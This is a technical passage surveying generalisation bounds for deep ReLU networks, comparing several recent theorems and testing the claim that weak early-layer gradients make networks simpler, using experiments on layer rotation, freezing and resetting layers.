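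The cumulative loss tended to fall as the networks got larger, which Wang and Ma connect with the better generalisation of large networks. But the bound raises the cumulative loss to the power of half the number of layers, which removes the advantage. The last column leaves out $\kappa$ and the factor in front.

| Network | Weight layers | Cumulative loss | Cumulative loss to the power $L/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
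| VGG-11 | 11 | 15.51 | 3.5 million |
| VGG-13 | 13 | 9.52 | 2.3 million |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 6.60 | 3.6 million |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7.88 | 330 million |

All of these bounds are still vacuous when divided by $\sqrt N=100$, where $N=10{,}000$ is the number of training images in the two classes. The deepest network has about half the cumulative loss of the shallowest, but its bound is nearly a hundred times larger.

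### A start with norm one in every layer

Even if training adds nothing, the bound is small only if $\kappa$ is small. Wang and Ma give each weight a variance of $\kappa^2$ divided by the number of weights in its layer, with $\kappa$ of order one, and describe this as similar to standard practice. That is right for an output layer with a single unit and for a convolutional layer with a single filter, because the number of weights equals the number of inputs to each unit. But a square fully connected layer of width $n$ has $n^2$ weights, so the variance is $\kappa^2/n^2$, which is smaller than the standard $2/n$ by a factor that grows with $n$.

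The effect on the signal follows from the rule that a random ReLU layer with weight variance $\sigma^2$ multiplies the mean squared length of the activations by $n\sigma^2/2$. With $\sigma^2=\kappa^2/n^2$, the factor is

$$\frac n2\cdot\frac{\kappa^2}{n^2}=\frac{\kappa^2}{2n}.$$

For $\kappa=1$ and $n=1024$, each layer cuts the mean squared signal to $1/2048$ of its size, both forward and backward. The table applies this to a network with five weight layers, 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units in each hidden layer. It shows the gradient of the output with respect to one square layer's weights, for an input of length 1. The last column gives the bound's first term before training, for 50,000 examples.

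| Starting weights | Product of the five layer norms | Typical gradient of a square layer | First term of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa=1$ | 1 | 0.0000076 | 0.016 |
| $\kappa=2$ | 32 | 0.00012 | 0.52 |
| $\kappa=6$ | 7,776 | 0.0099 | 126 |
| Variance $2/n$ | 5.9 million | 1 | 96,000 |

With these random initializations, networks with a small complexity term also have tiny initial gradients. The gradients are equally small in all four square layers and 32 times smaller in the output layer, so the whole network learns slowly at first.

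The delay has a lower bound that doesn't depend on the data. At $\kappa=1$ each square layer starts with a spectral norm of about 0.0625, and no layer's spectral norm can grow faster than the product of the other layers' spectral norms times the average error. With targets of size at most 1, gradient flow therefore needs at least about 125 units of time before the network can output 0.5 on an input of length 1. By comparison, the error on a single example halves in about 0.14 units from the standard initialization.

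The step-size schedule makes this worse. It requires $\eta T_0$ to be at most of order $\kappa^2/C^2$, or about 1 here. If we take the unstated constant to be 1, the schedule needs more than 100 million blocks to reach 125 units of time. The theorem for gradient descent still holds, but at this width it mostly applies to networks that have not yet learned anything. The theorem for gradient flow has no such restriction.

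The wait can also increase the cumulative loss. If half the targets are 0 and half are 1, a network that outputs 0 has $r=0.71$ and $C=1$, so the limit on the squared norm grows by 0.41 per unit of time while the true norm hardly changes. Over 125 units, the limit grows by about 52. The proof still holds if we replace $C$ with the root mean square of the targets, and the growth limit is then zero for a network that outputs 0.

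The trade-off comes from the random weights, since rank-one layers of norm 1 could pass the signal on unchanged. The bound does not depend on the width, partly because of how Wang and Ma choose the starting weights. If those weights had variance $2/n$, the bound would depend on the width through the layer norms.

### Measuring from the standard start

The alternative is to start with variance $2/n$ and measure only how far the weights move from their initial values. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this in the lazy regime, where a network is so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model in its weights. The paper considers $L$ layers trained by full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss, with inputs of length 1 and fixed output weights of $+1$ or $-1$. The initial weights have variance 1 and each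 layer multiplies its output by $\sqrt{2/n}$, which gives the same initial signals as variance $2/n$.

Their main assumption concerns the gradients before training. Each input $x_i$ has a gradient $\partial f/\partial W$ at the random start, which serves as a long list of features. The data are separable with margin $\gamma$ if there is a direction $W_*$ of length 1 in weight space such that

$$y_i\Big\langle W_*,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial W}\Big\rangle\ge\gamma\quad\text{for every training example.}$$

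Moving the weights a distance $2\log T/\gamma$ along $W_*$, where $T$ is the number of training steps, then classifies every example correctly with a loss of at most $1/T$. Call this point $\bar W$. For $T=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=1$ it lies about 14 from the start. Gradient descent doesn't know where $\bar W$ is, but Li and colleagues prove that each step satisfies

$$\|W(t+1)-\bar W\|^2\le\|W(t)-\bar W\|^2-\eta\,\mathrm{Loss}(W(t))+3\eta\,\mathrm{Loss}(\bar W).$$

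As long as the training loss is more than three times the loss at $\bar W$, the weights move closer to $\bar W$. Summing over the steps shows that the weights stay close to $\bar W$ and that the average training loss falls roughly as $1/(\gamma^2\eta T)$.

The inequality would hold for a convex loss, and a network's loss is nearly convex where its output is nearly linear in the weights. Within a distance $R$ of the initial weights, the output differs from a linear function of the weights by at most about $L^{8/3}R^{4/3}/n^{1/6}$. Because of this near-linearity, the networks near $\bar W$ have a Rademacher complexity of order $\sqrt{F/N}$, where $F$ is roughly the squared distance from the initial weights to $\bar W$, with no explicit depth factor or product of layer norms.

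The final theorem limits the expected loss on new examples, averaged over the steps of training. Up to constants and logarithms, it is at most

$$\frac{L^6}{N\gamma^2}.$$

The bound falls like $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$ because the training loss is close to zero, where the gap is smaller than the general theorem allows. The factor $L^6$ comes from the largest loss that any network near $\bar W$ could have on any input. Tracking the disturbance one layer at a time, as in earlier proofs, gives a factor that grows exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues first control the disturbance on a fine grid of inputs and use the crude exponential estimate only for the small gaps between grid points. The number of grid points is exponential in $L$, but the required width grows only with its logarithm.

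### How much the depth factor and the width condition cost

Li and colleagues compare this with two earlier results for deep networks. One, from 2025, also falls like $1/N$ but has a factor $e^{O(L)}$ and requires smooth activations. The other, from 2021, covers ReLU networks and has a polynomial version for very wide ones, with leading term $L^{3/2}/(\gamma\sqrt N)$. The new bound's contribution for ReLU networks is therefore to combine polynomial dependence on depth with the $1/N$ rate. Its improvement over the exponential factor depends on the unstated constant in $O(L)$. If the factor were exactly $e^L$, it would be 148 at five layers, compared with 15,625 for $L^6$, and $L^6$ would be smaller only from 17 layers.

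At $L=5$ and $\gamma=1$, bringing $L^6/(N\gamma^2)$ down to 0.1 takes about 156,000 examples, before constants and logarithms. At $\gamma=0.1$ it takes about 16 million.

The width condition is far more restrictive. The departure from linearity is small only if $n^{1/6}$ exceeds $L^{8/3}R^{4/3}$, so $n$ must exceed $L^{16}R^8$. Since $R$ is of order $1/\gamma$, the training result needs $n\gtrsim L^{16}/\gamma^8$ up to logarithms. The 2021 analysis needed $L^{22}/\gamma^8$. For five layers, $L^{16}$ is about 150 billion units per layer, even with $\gamma=1$. At the same depth and a width of 1,024, the estimated departure from linearity is about $23R^{4/3}$, so the estimate is useless for a classifier whose outputs are around 1.

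The theorem about new examples requires an even wider network, because its width condition includes another factor of $N^3d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 numbers each, the required width is about $6\times10^{28}$. No network of this size can exist, so the theorem describes a mathematical limit in which the weights barely change. Even at a width of 150 billion and $\gamma=1$, a square layer starts with a Frobenius norm of 150 billion and moves by roughly 14.

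Depth can also affect the bound through the margin $\gamma$. In an infinitely wide and very deep ReLU network, the gradients of distinct inputs have a cosine of $\frac14$ (see the section on depth before training). If the two classes are equally common, the largest possible margin then satisfies $\gamma^2\approx 3L/(4N)$. This means $N\gamma^2$ no longer grows with $N$, so the bound doesn't improve with more data. The factor $L^6$ therefore measures how much depth worsens the bound only if the margin stays fixed as layers are added, but the margin must eventually shrink.

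The experiments test only two-layer networks. Li and colleagues trained networks of width 128 on a classification problem where the label depends on two of $d$ coordinates and the others are noise. The margin is of order $1/d$, so the theory predicts a test error proportional to $d^2/N$. The measured error was about $0.15\,d^2/N$, both when they varied the number of examples $N$ at $d=6$ and when they varied $d$ at $N=64$. The theorem's conditions would require a width of well over a million here, even before the factor for the margin. The prediction holds far outside those conditions, which suggests that the width requirement comes from the method of proof, at least for shallow networks.

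### Adding up gradients instead of norms

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, avoid weight norms and near-linearity. Under gradient flow, the loss on any example $z$ changes at a rate given by the inner products between its gradient and those of the training examples. Integrating over the run gives

$$\ell(w_T,z)=\ell(w_0,z)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\int_0^T\big\langle\nabla\ell(w_t,z),\nabla\ell(w_t,z_i)\big\rangle\,dt,$$

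where $\ell(w_t,z)$ is the loss on $z$ at time $t$. The trained network's loss is therefore a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, where training itself determines the similarity. Standard theory for such sums leads to a main term

$$\Gamma=2\sqrt{\mathrm{Loss}(0)-\mathrm{Loss}(T)}\;\sqrt{\frac1N\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\int_0^T\|\nabla\ell(w_t,z_i)\|^2\,dt}.$$

Depth affects these bounds only through the gradients. In a ReLU network with initial weight variance $2/n$ and inputs of norm 1, the gradient of the output with respect to each layer's weights has norm about 1 at initialization, so the squared gradient norm summed over all layers is about $L$. If the gradients stayed this size during training, $\Gamma$ would grow like $\sqrt L$. But if the layer norms grow, the gradient can grow like a product of $L-1$ of them, which would make the bounds exponential in depth again.

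The theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that both the loss and its gradient change at a limited rate as the weights change. ReLU networks don't meet the condition on the gradient, which jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. The bound also includes a remainder of order $\sqrt{T/N}$ for long runs in the non-convex case, so the guarantee is lost once the training time $T$ is comparable to the number of examples $N$. For SGD the remainder is of order $T/\sqrt N$, which is larger.

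In Chen and colleagues' experiments, $\Gamma$ followed the measured gap closely. For a smooth two-layer network with 400 hidden units, trained to classify 4,000 images of cats and dogs, $\Gamma$ rose and then levelled off with the gap, and it was larger when the labels were noisier. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues for the same network was 12,557. But Chen and colleagues plot only the main term of their own bound, without the remainder, so the plots are better evidence that $\Gamma$ tracks the gap than that the full bound is tight. $\Gamma$ also tracked the gap in an 18-layer residual network trained on all of CIFAR-10.

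### A solution that gradient descent doesn't find

*Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound with no depth factor, but only for networks built by hand. It assumes that there are no more training examples than input dimensions, that the inputs are linearly independent, and that the layers never get wider towards the output. The first layer then maps each training input to its target by linear algebra. Every later layer copies the result forward with a spectral norm of 1, so extra layers don't increase the product of spectral norms. The error on a test point depends only on how close the point and its target are to some training example after the first layer.

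Bapu and colleagues tested this on MNIST using networks with one hidden layer, 20 to 200 training images and only 20 test images. For the constructed networks, the bound averaged 1.22 times the test error. For networks trained by SGD from random weights, the ratio was between 29 and 48, because the later layers no longer had a spectral norm of 1. With deeper trained networks, the bound grew with depth, although less so when there were few examples. When training began at the constructed solution, the results hardly changed because the loss there is already zero. Bapu and colleagues therefore show that a deep network can fit a small dataset without the bound growing with depth, but in their experiments SGD from random weights did not reach such a solution.

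### Bounds that use weight decay

Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, track the learned function, rather than the weight norms, along the training path. They divide the input space into cells, one around each training input, and split the test error into three parts: how poorly the training labels represent the true function in their cells, the remaining training error, and how much the network's output varies within each cell.

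Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the upper limit on this variation by $1-2\eta\lambda$ at each step. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, the limit takes about 50,000 steps to fall 2.7-fold. The training error can fall much sooner, which would explain why some networks start to generalise long after they have fitted their data.

The variation doesn't fall to zero, because some terms remain. One grows like $3L(L+1)(L+3)$, which is 720 for $L=5$ residual blocks, times a measure of how far the blocks are from homogeneous. Another is the gradient of the training loss divided by $\lambda$, so with $\lambda=0.0001$ even a gradient of length 0.001 contributes ten times an unspecified constant. The explicit depth factors are polynomial, but the constants include bounds on the network over a whole ball of weights, and these bounds can grow quickly with depth.

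The analysis covers residual networks trained on squared error. It excludes ReLUs because it assumes that every block is a smooth, analytic function. It also assumes that at least one layer has more weights than the number of examples times the input dimension. To guarantee a low training error, Wang and colleagues further assume that a set of perfect fits separates the starting weights from the region near zero, so the weights must pass close to a perfect fit as weight decay pulls them towards zero. They don't show that standard random starting weights satisfy this condition.

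## Whether weak gradients in early layers make a network simpler

Generalisation bounds measured from the starting weights suggest that depth might make a network simpler by itself:

1. In a deep network, the layers nearest the input receive smaller gradients than the others.
2. These layers therefore move less from their starting weights.
3. Less movement makes the complexity term of the bound smaller.
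4. The network therefore generalises better.

Each step in the argument that weak gradients in early layers make a network simpler holds in some networks but not all. The conclusion fails most clearly in networks whose early-layer weights don't change at all during training.

### Early layers often learn first

*Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) describes it as a classic, widely held belief that early layers receive smaller gradients. The lecture notes *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) give the textbook version, using a network with four hidden layers of 30 units trained on MNIST. Early in training, units near the input change only slightly, and they change less when the network has more hidden layers. The notes attribute this to saturating units and add that even the first layers begin to learn faster later in training.

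The belief that early layers get weak gradients is right for saturating units and for networks with sizeable random biases. Applying it to a plain ReLU network at random initialization confuses the backward signal, which can shrink towards the input, with the weight gradient, which doesn't.

*SVCCA* (2017) reports that image classifiers broadly converge from the input upwards, and *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* cites a 2023 finding that shallow layers often converge faster than deep ones because their part of the loss surface is smoother. A layer that has converged also has a small gradient, which can be mistaken for a vanishing gradient if it is measured only late in training. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) notes that it is unclear whether shallow layers stop changing because they have reached a good state or because the gradient no longer reaches them. A layer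 would stay near its starting weights only if its gradient had been weak throughout training.

### Equal growth and unequal distance

Under gradient flow, all layers' squared norms change by the same amount, but layers can still travel different distances because a layer can change direction without changing its norm. One example is a single hidden unit, $f(x)=v\max(0,w\cdot x)$, trained with squared error on the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with targets 0.28 and 0.96, starting at $w=(0.96,0.28)$ and $v=1$.

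| Layer | Start | End | Change in squared norm | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0 | 0.96 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output weight dips during training and then returns to 1, while the first layer turns by 57°.

When the norms grow, their squares grow equally, so layers with small norms must move further than layers with large ones. In the width-1024 network, adding 100 to every squared norm raises a hidden layer's norm from 45.3 to 46.3 and the output layer's from 1.4 to 10.1. The hidden layer must therefore move at least 1.1 and the output layer at least 8.7.

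Adam further weakens the link between the size of a layer's gradient and the distance its weights move, because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Its first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, whether the gradient is 1 or 0.001. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weights of a hidden layer of width 1024 move a total distance of about 1.02 and those of the output layer move 0.032. Each distance is 2.3% of the layer's starting norm.

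Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2018), in *Layer rotation*, found that Adam's second-moment estimates differ far more between layers than within them, so its main effect is to give each layer its own learning rate. In their convolutional networks, plain SGD usually rotated the weights of the first layers most, while Adam-type methods rotated those of the last layers most. The argument that weak gradients keep early layers from changing much predicts the opposite for SGD.

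In normalised layers trained with weight decay, the size of the gradient eventually stops affecting the relative step under both SGD and AdamW. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) gives the expected turn per step as $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda/(1+\alpha)}$ for SGD with momentum $\alpha$, and as $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)}$ for AdamW with momentum setting $\beta_1$. SGD with $\eta=0.1$, $\lambda=0.0001$ and $\alpha=0.9$ and AdamW with $\eta=0.001$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\beta_1=0.9$ both turn each layer by about 0.19° per step.

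### What an unmoved layer still adds to the bound

For two layers with spectral norms $s_1$ and $s_2$ that have moved distances $D_1$ and $D_2$, the weight-dependent part of a spectral bound measured from the start is roughly

$$s_1s_2\left(\frac{D_1}{s_1}+\frac{D_2}{s_2}\right)=s_2D_1+s_1D_2 .$$

Bartlett and colleagues combine the same two terms with different powers. In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) prove a bound for convolutional networks that also multiplies each layer's distance by the other layers' spectral norms.

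If the first layer doesn't move, $s_2D_1$ is zero, but $s_1D_2$ still includes the full spectral norm of the unmoved layer. In the table, the first layer is random and square, with width 1024 and spectral norm 2.83. The output weights start at norm 1.41 and move at right angles to their initial vector.

| Case | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | $s_2D_1+s_1D_2$ | Product of Frobenius norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers move | 1 | 5 | 19.3 | 235 |
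| First layer stays put | 0 | 5 | 14.1 | 235 |
| First layer stays put, output layer compensates | 0 | 8 | 22.6 | 368 |

If the first layer doesn't move, the spectral expression is about a quarter lower and the Frobenius product is unchanged. But if the output layer moves further to compensate, both measures end up higher than if the first layer had moved. In a five-layer network where only the last layer moves, the four unmoved square layers still multiply its distance from initialization by $2.83^4=64$.

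A toy dataset in Chatterjee and Zielinski's *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) shows why the remaining weights may have to compensate. Each of four training examples for a linear model has one feature of its own and one feature that all examples share. Gradient descent from zero puts 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each private one, so the weights move a distance of 0.89. The model's output on a fifth example is 0.8 times the correct value. If we freeze the shared weight at zero, the four private weights must each reach 1, so the distance rises to 2.0 and the output on the fifth example is 0. Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that gradient descent generalises when the examples' gradients reinforce one another, as they do here on the shared feature. On this account, a short distance is a by-product of a pattern that the examples share, and blocking the weights that carry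 the pattern increases both the distance and the test error.

An unmoved first layer does simplify the bound a lot in one case, when we decide before seeing the data to keep that layer at its random weights. The layer is then a fixed function, and only the output weights can adapt to the data, so the linear bound from the section on Rademacher complexity applies to the hidden outputs, which are about as long as the inputs. With inputs of length 1, output weights of norm 5.2, a margin of 1 and 50,000 examples, the bound is about 0.023. Ordinary training does not guarantee this bound, because a layer that moved little on one training set could have moved further on another.

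### Networks whose early layers never learn

An untrained network has moved no distance from its initialisation and, as Chatterji and colleagues note, has a generalisation gap of about zero. But on ten equally common classes, it gets about 90% of both training and test examples wrong. A small complexity term limits the gap, so it indicates a good network only if the training error is also low.

A network that trains only its output layer computes a weighted sum of random features. It can fit many datasets, but some simple functions are hard for it to approximate. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) considers inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions. It proves that, for a suitable target consisting of a single ReLU unit, random features can't bring the average squared error below 1/50 unless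 the number of features times the largest output weight is exponential in $d$. This holds even when the features are random networks of any depth. Gradient methods easily learn a single ReLU unit when they can adjust its incoming weights, so freezing the hidden layers reduces accuracy on this target, and no reduction in complexity can make up for that loss.

On easier data, networks can do nearly as well without learning features. Zhang and Louis (2025) note in *Position* that Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks with random features, closely match trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

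In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained residual networks with every residual block except the first in each stage frozen at its random starting weights. The frozen layers were therefore spread across the network rather than concentrated near the input. The networks were trained without batch normalisation or weight decay. The table gives test error in percent.

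| Dataset and network | Fully trained | Blocks frozen at random weights | Same blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 8.40 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet152 | 8.54 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 34.74 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 31.74 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

Freezing raised the error in every case, and by more on the harder dataset. In ResNet50, frozen random blocks were worse than no blocks.

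Training a few units in each layer recovers part of the fit lost by freezing them all. He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, keep some units in each hidden layer at random weights and train the others. For two-layer networks with five-dimensional inputs and a poorly matched starting scale, their bound on the approximation error is about 1,600 times smaller when all units train than when none do. Training 4.1% of the units achieves 90% of that reduction, but the bound is still about 160 times larger than with full training. Their experiments, on networks of up to 15 layers, show a similar pattern, with large gains from the first units trained. But they measure training error, so they show how freezing units affects fit, not generalisation.

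Freezing early layers after they have learned is much less harmful. In *SVCCA*, freezing layers one after another from the input upwards saved computation and improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Brock and Lim (2017), in *FreezeOut*, saved up to 20% of training time with a similar method. It didn't reduce accuracy in residual networks, but it reduced accuracy by 3% in DenseNets (networks in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones) and didn't help VGG networks. *Egeria* (2022) reports that freezing layers of a 56-layer residual network too early lowered accuracy by nearly 2%. In *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation* (2025), freezing the shallow layers at epoch 150 still made test accuracy slightly lower and less stable. Early layers can therefore stop changing with little loss of accuracy once they have learned useful features, but by then they may be far from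 their random start.

### Layer by layer, distance and test error

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer tested directly whether keeping some layers near their starting weights helps. They measured each layer's rotation by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between its current and starting weights. A distance of 0 means the layer hasn't turned, and 1 means its current weights are at right angles to the starting weights. They also designed a training method that fixes how far each layer turns per step and keeps its norm constant.

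One study trained convolutional networks on five image classification tasks, varying how fast each layer's weight vector rotated. In one setting the first layer rotated at about a hundredth of the last layer's rate, and in another the ratio was reversed. All settings reached about 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy differed by up to 30 percentage points. On all five tasks, the best setting rotated every layer at the same rate, and nearly all layers ended at a cosine distance of about 1 from their initial weights. For the square layer of width 1024, that would be a Euclidean distance of 64, the same as the distance to a fresh random draw. Keeping the early layers close to their initial weights therefore lowered these networks' test accuracy.

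The rule that more rotation is better had exceptions. With plain SGD at high learning rates, some layers rotated abruptly without lowering the loss, and test accuracy fell. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer have no theory for the rule, and their evidence covers only image classifiers from 2018 and 2019.

These results don't necessarily contradict Nagarajan and Kolter's finding that larger distances went with noisier labels and worse generalisation. Nagarajan and Kolter varied the data and the size of the network under a nearly fixed training procedure, and memorising noisy labels takes extra movement. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer varied the training procedure on fixed, clean data, where a larger rotation rate lets the layers develop their features more fully. Larger distances can therefore go with higher test error in the first study and lower test error in the second.

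Wang and Yang (2022), in *With Greater Distance Comes Worse Performance*, examined the distance of each layer separately. They trained networks of five fully connected ReLU layers with SGD for 10,000 epochs, varying the width and the share of shuffled labels. They repeated each run three times on MNIST and six times on CIFAR-10. In the early layers, the relation between distance and generalisation gap split into two curves, one for networks too small to fit the data and one for larger networks. Towards the output the curves merged, and a larger distance went with a larger gap. Resetting the last layers to their starting weights after training usually lowered the test loss, whereas resetting early layers usually raised it.

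In these networks the early layers learned patterns that carry over to new data, and the late layers mostly stored the rest, including the shuffled labels. If the gradients of the early layers had been too weak to move them, the late layers would have had more to store. Wang and Yang tested only fully connected networks. The varying label noise also causes much of the movement in the last layers, so the relation may be weaker on clean data.

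How far a layer's weights move during training also doesn't show how much a trained network depends on that layer. Zhang, Bengio and Singer trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST, then reset one layer at a time to its starting weights. Resetting the first layer badly damaged the predictions, while resetting any other layer had little effect. Neither the Euclidean distance nor the largest change in any single weight matched this pattern.

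Comparing norms across training settings is even less reliable. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with small changes to the optimiser. With few training examples, the path norm was about $10^5$ under SGD with momentum and near $10^{-1}$ under Adam at the same learning rate. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it to between $10^5$ and $10^6$, yet the test error barely changed. Distance-based spectral measures also had high values of their instability score.

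### The version that survives

The argument holds if it is about the generalisation gap instead of the test error, and about layers, early or late, that can be reset to their random initial weights without raising the training error. The bound then only has to count what the other layers learned from the data.

Chatterji and colleagues turn this into a measure called network criticality. For each layer, they find how far the weights can move back towards their initial values, and how much random noise can be added on the way, before the training error passes a threshold. A layer whose weights can return almost to their initial values adds little to the total, even if they moved far during training. The researchers compared nine architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using a rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure correctly orders all the networks by generalisation gap and $-1$ if it reverses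 the order.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Network criticality | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Squared distance from the start | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Number of weights | 0.16 | 0 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | $-0.22$ | $-0.27$ |
| Product of spectral norms | $-0.33$ | $-0.47$ |

The products of norms order the networks worse than chance, partly because they grow very rapidly with depth. On CIFAR-10, the 101-layer residual network has a spectral product of $3\times10^{32}$ and a gap of 6.4%, while VGG-11 has a product of $10^6$ and a gap of 8.5%. Criticality is also only modestly successful. On CIFAR-10 it orders 28 of the 36 pairs correctly, but 14 of those 28 consist of a fully connected network and a convolutional one, whose gaps differ by a very large amount. Among the seven convolutional networks, criticality orders 14 of 21 pairs correctly, while distance orders 10 correctly and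 so does no better than guessing.

Resetting layers also simplifies a network less than the results for single layers suggest. In a network with five hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST, Zhang, Bengio and Singer could reset any single layer above the first without ruining the predictions, but not all of them together. Resetting every other layer, or about half of them, did work. A bound based on the number of weights grows with the square root of that number, so halving the number of weights lowers the bound by a factor of about 1.4. The reduced bound applies to the reset network, not the one that training produced.
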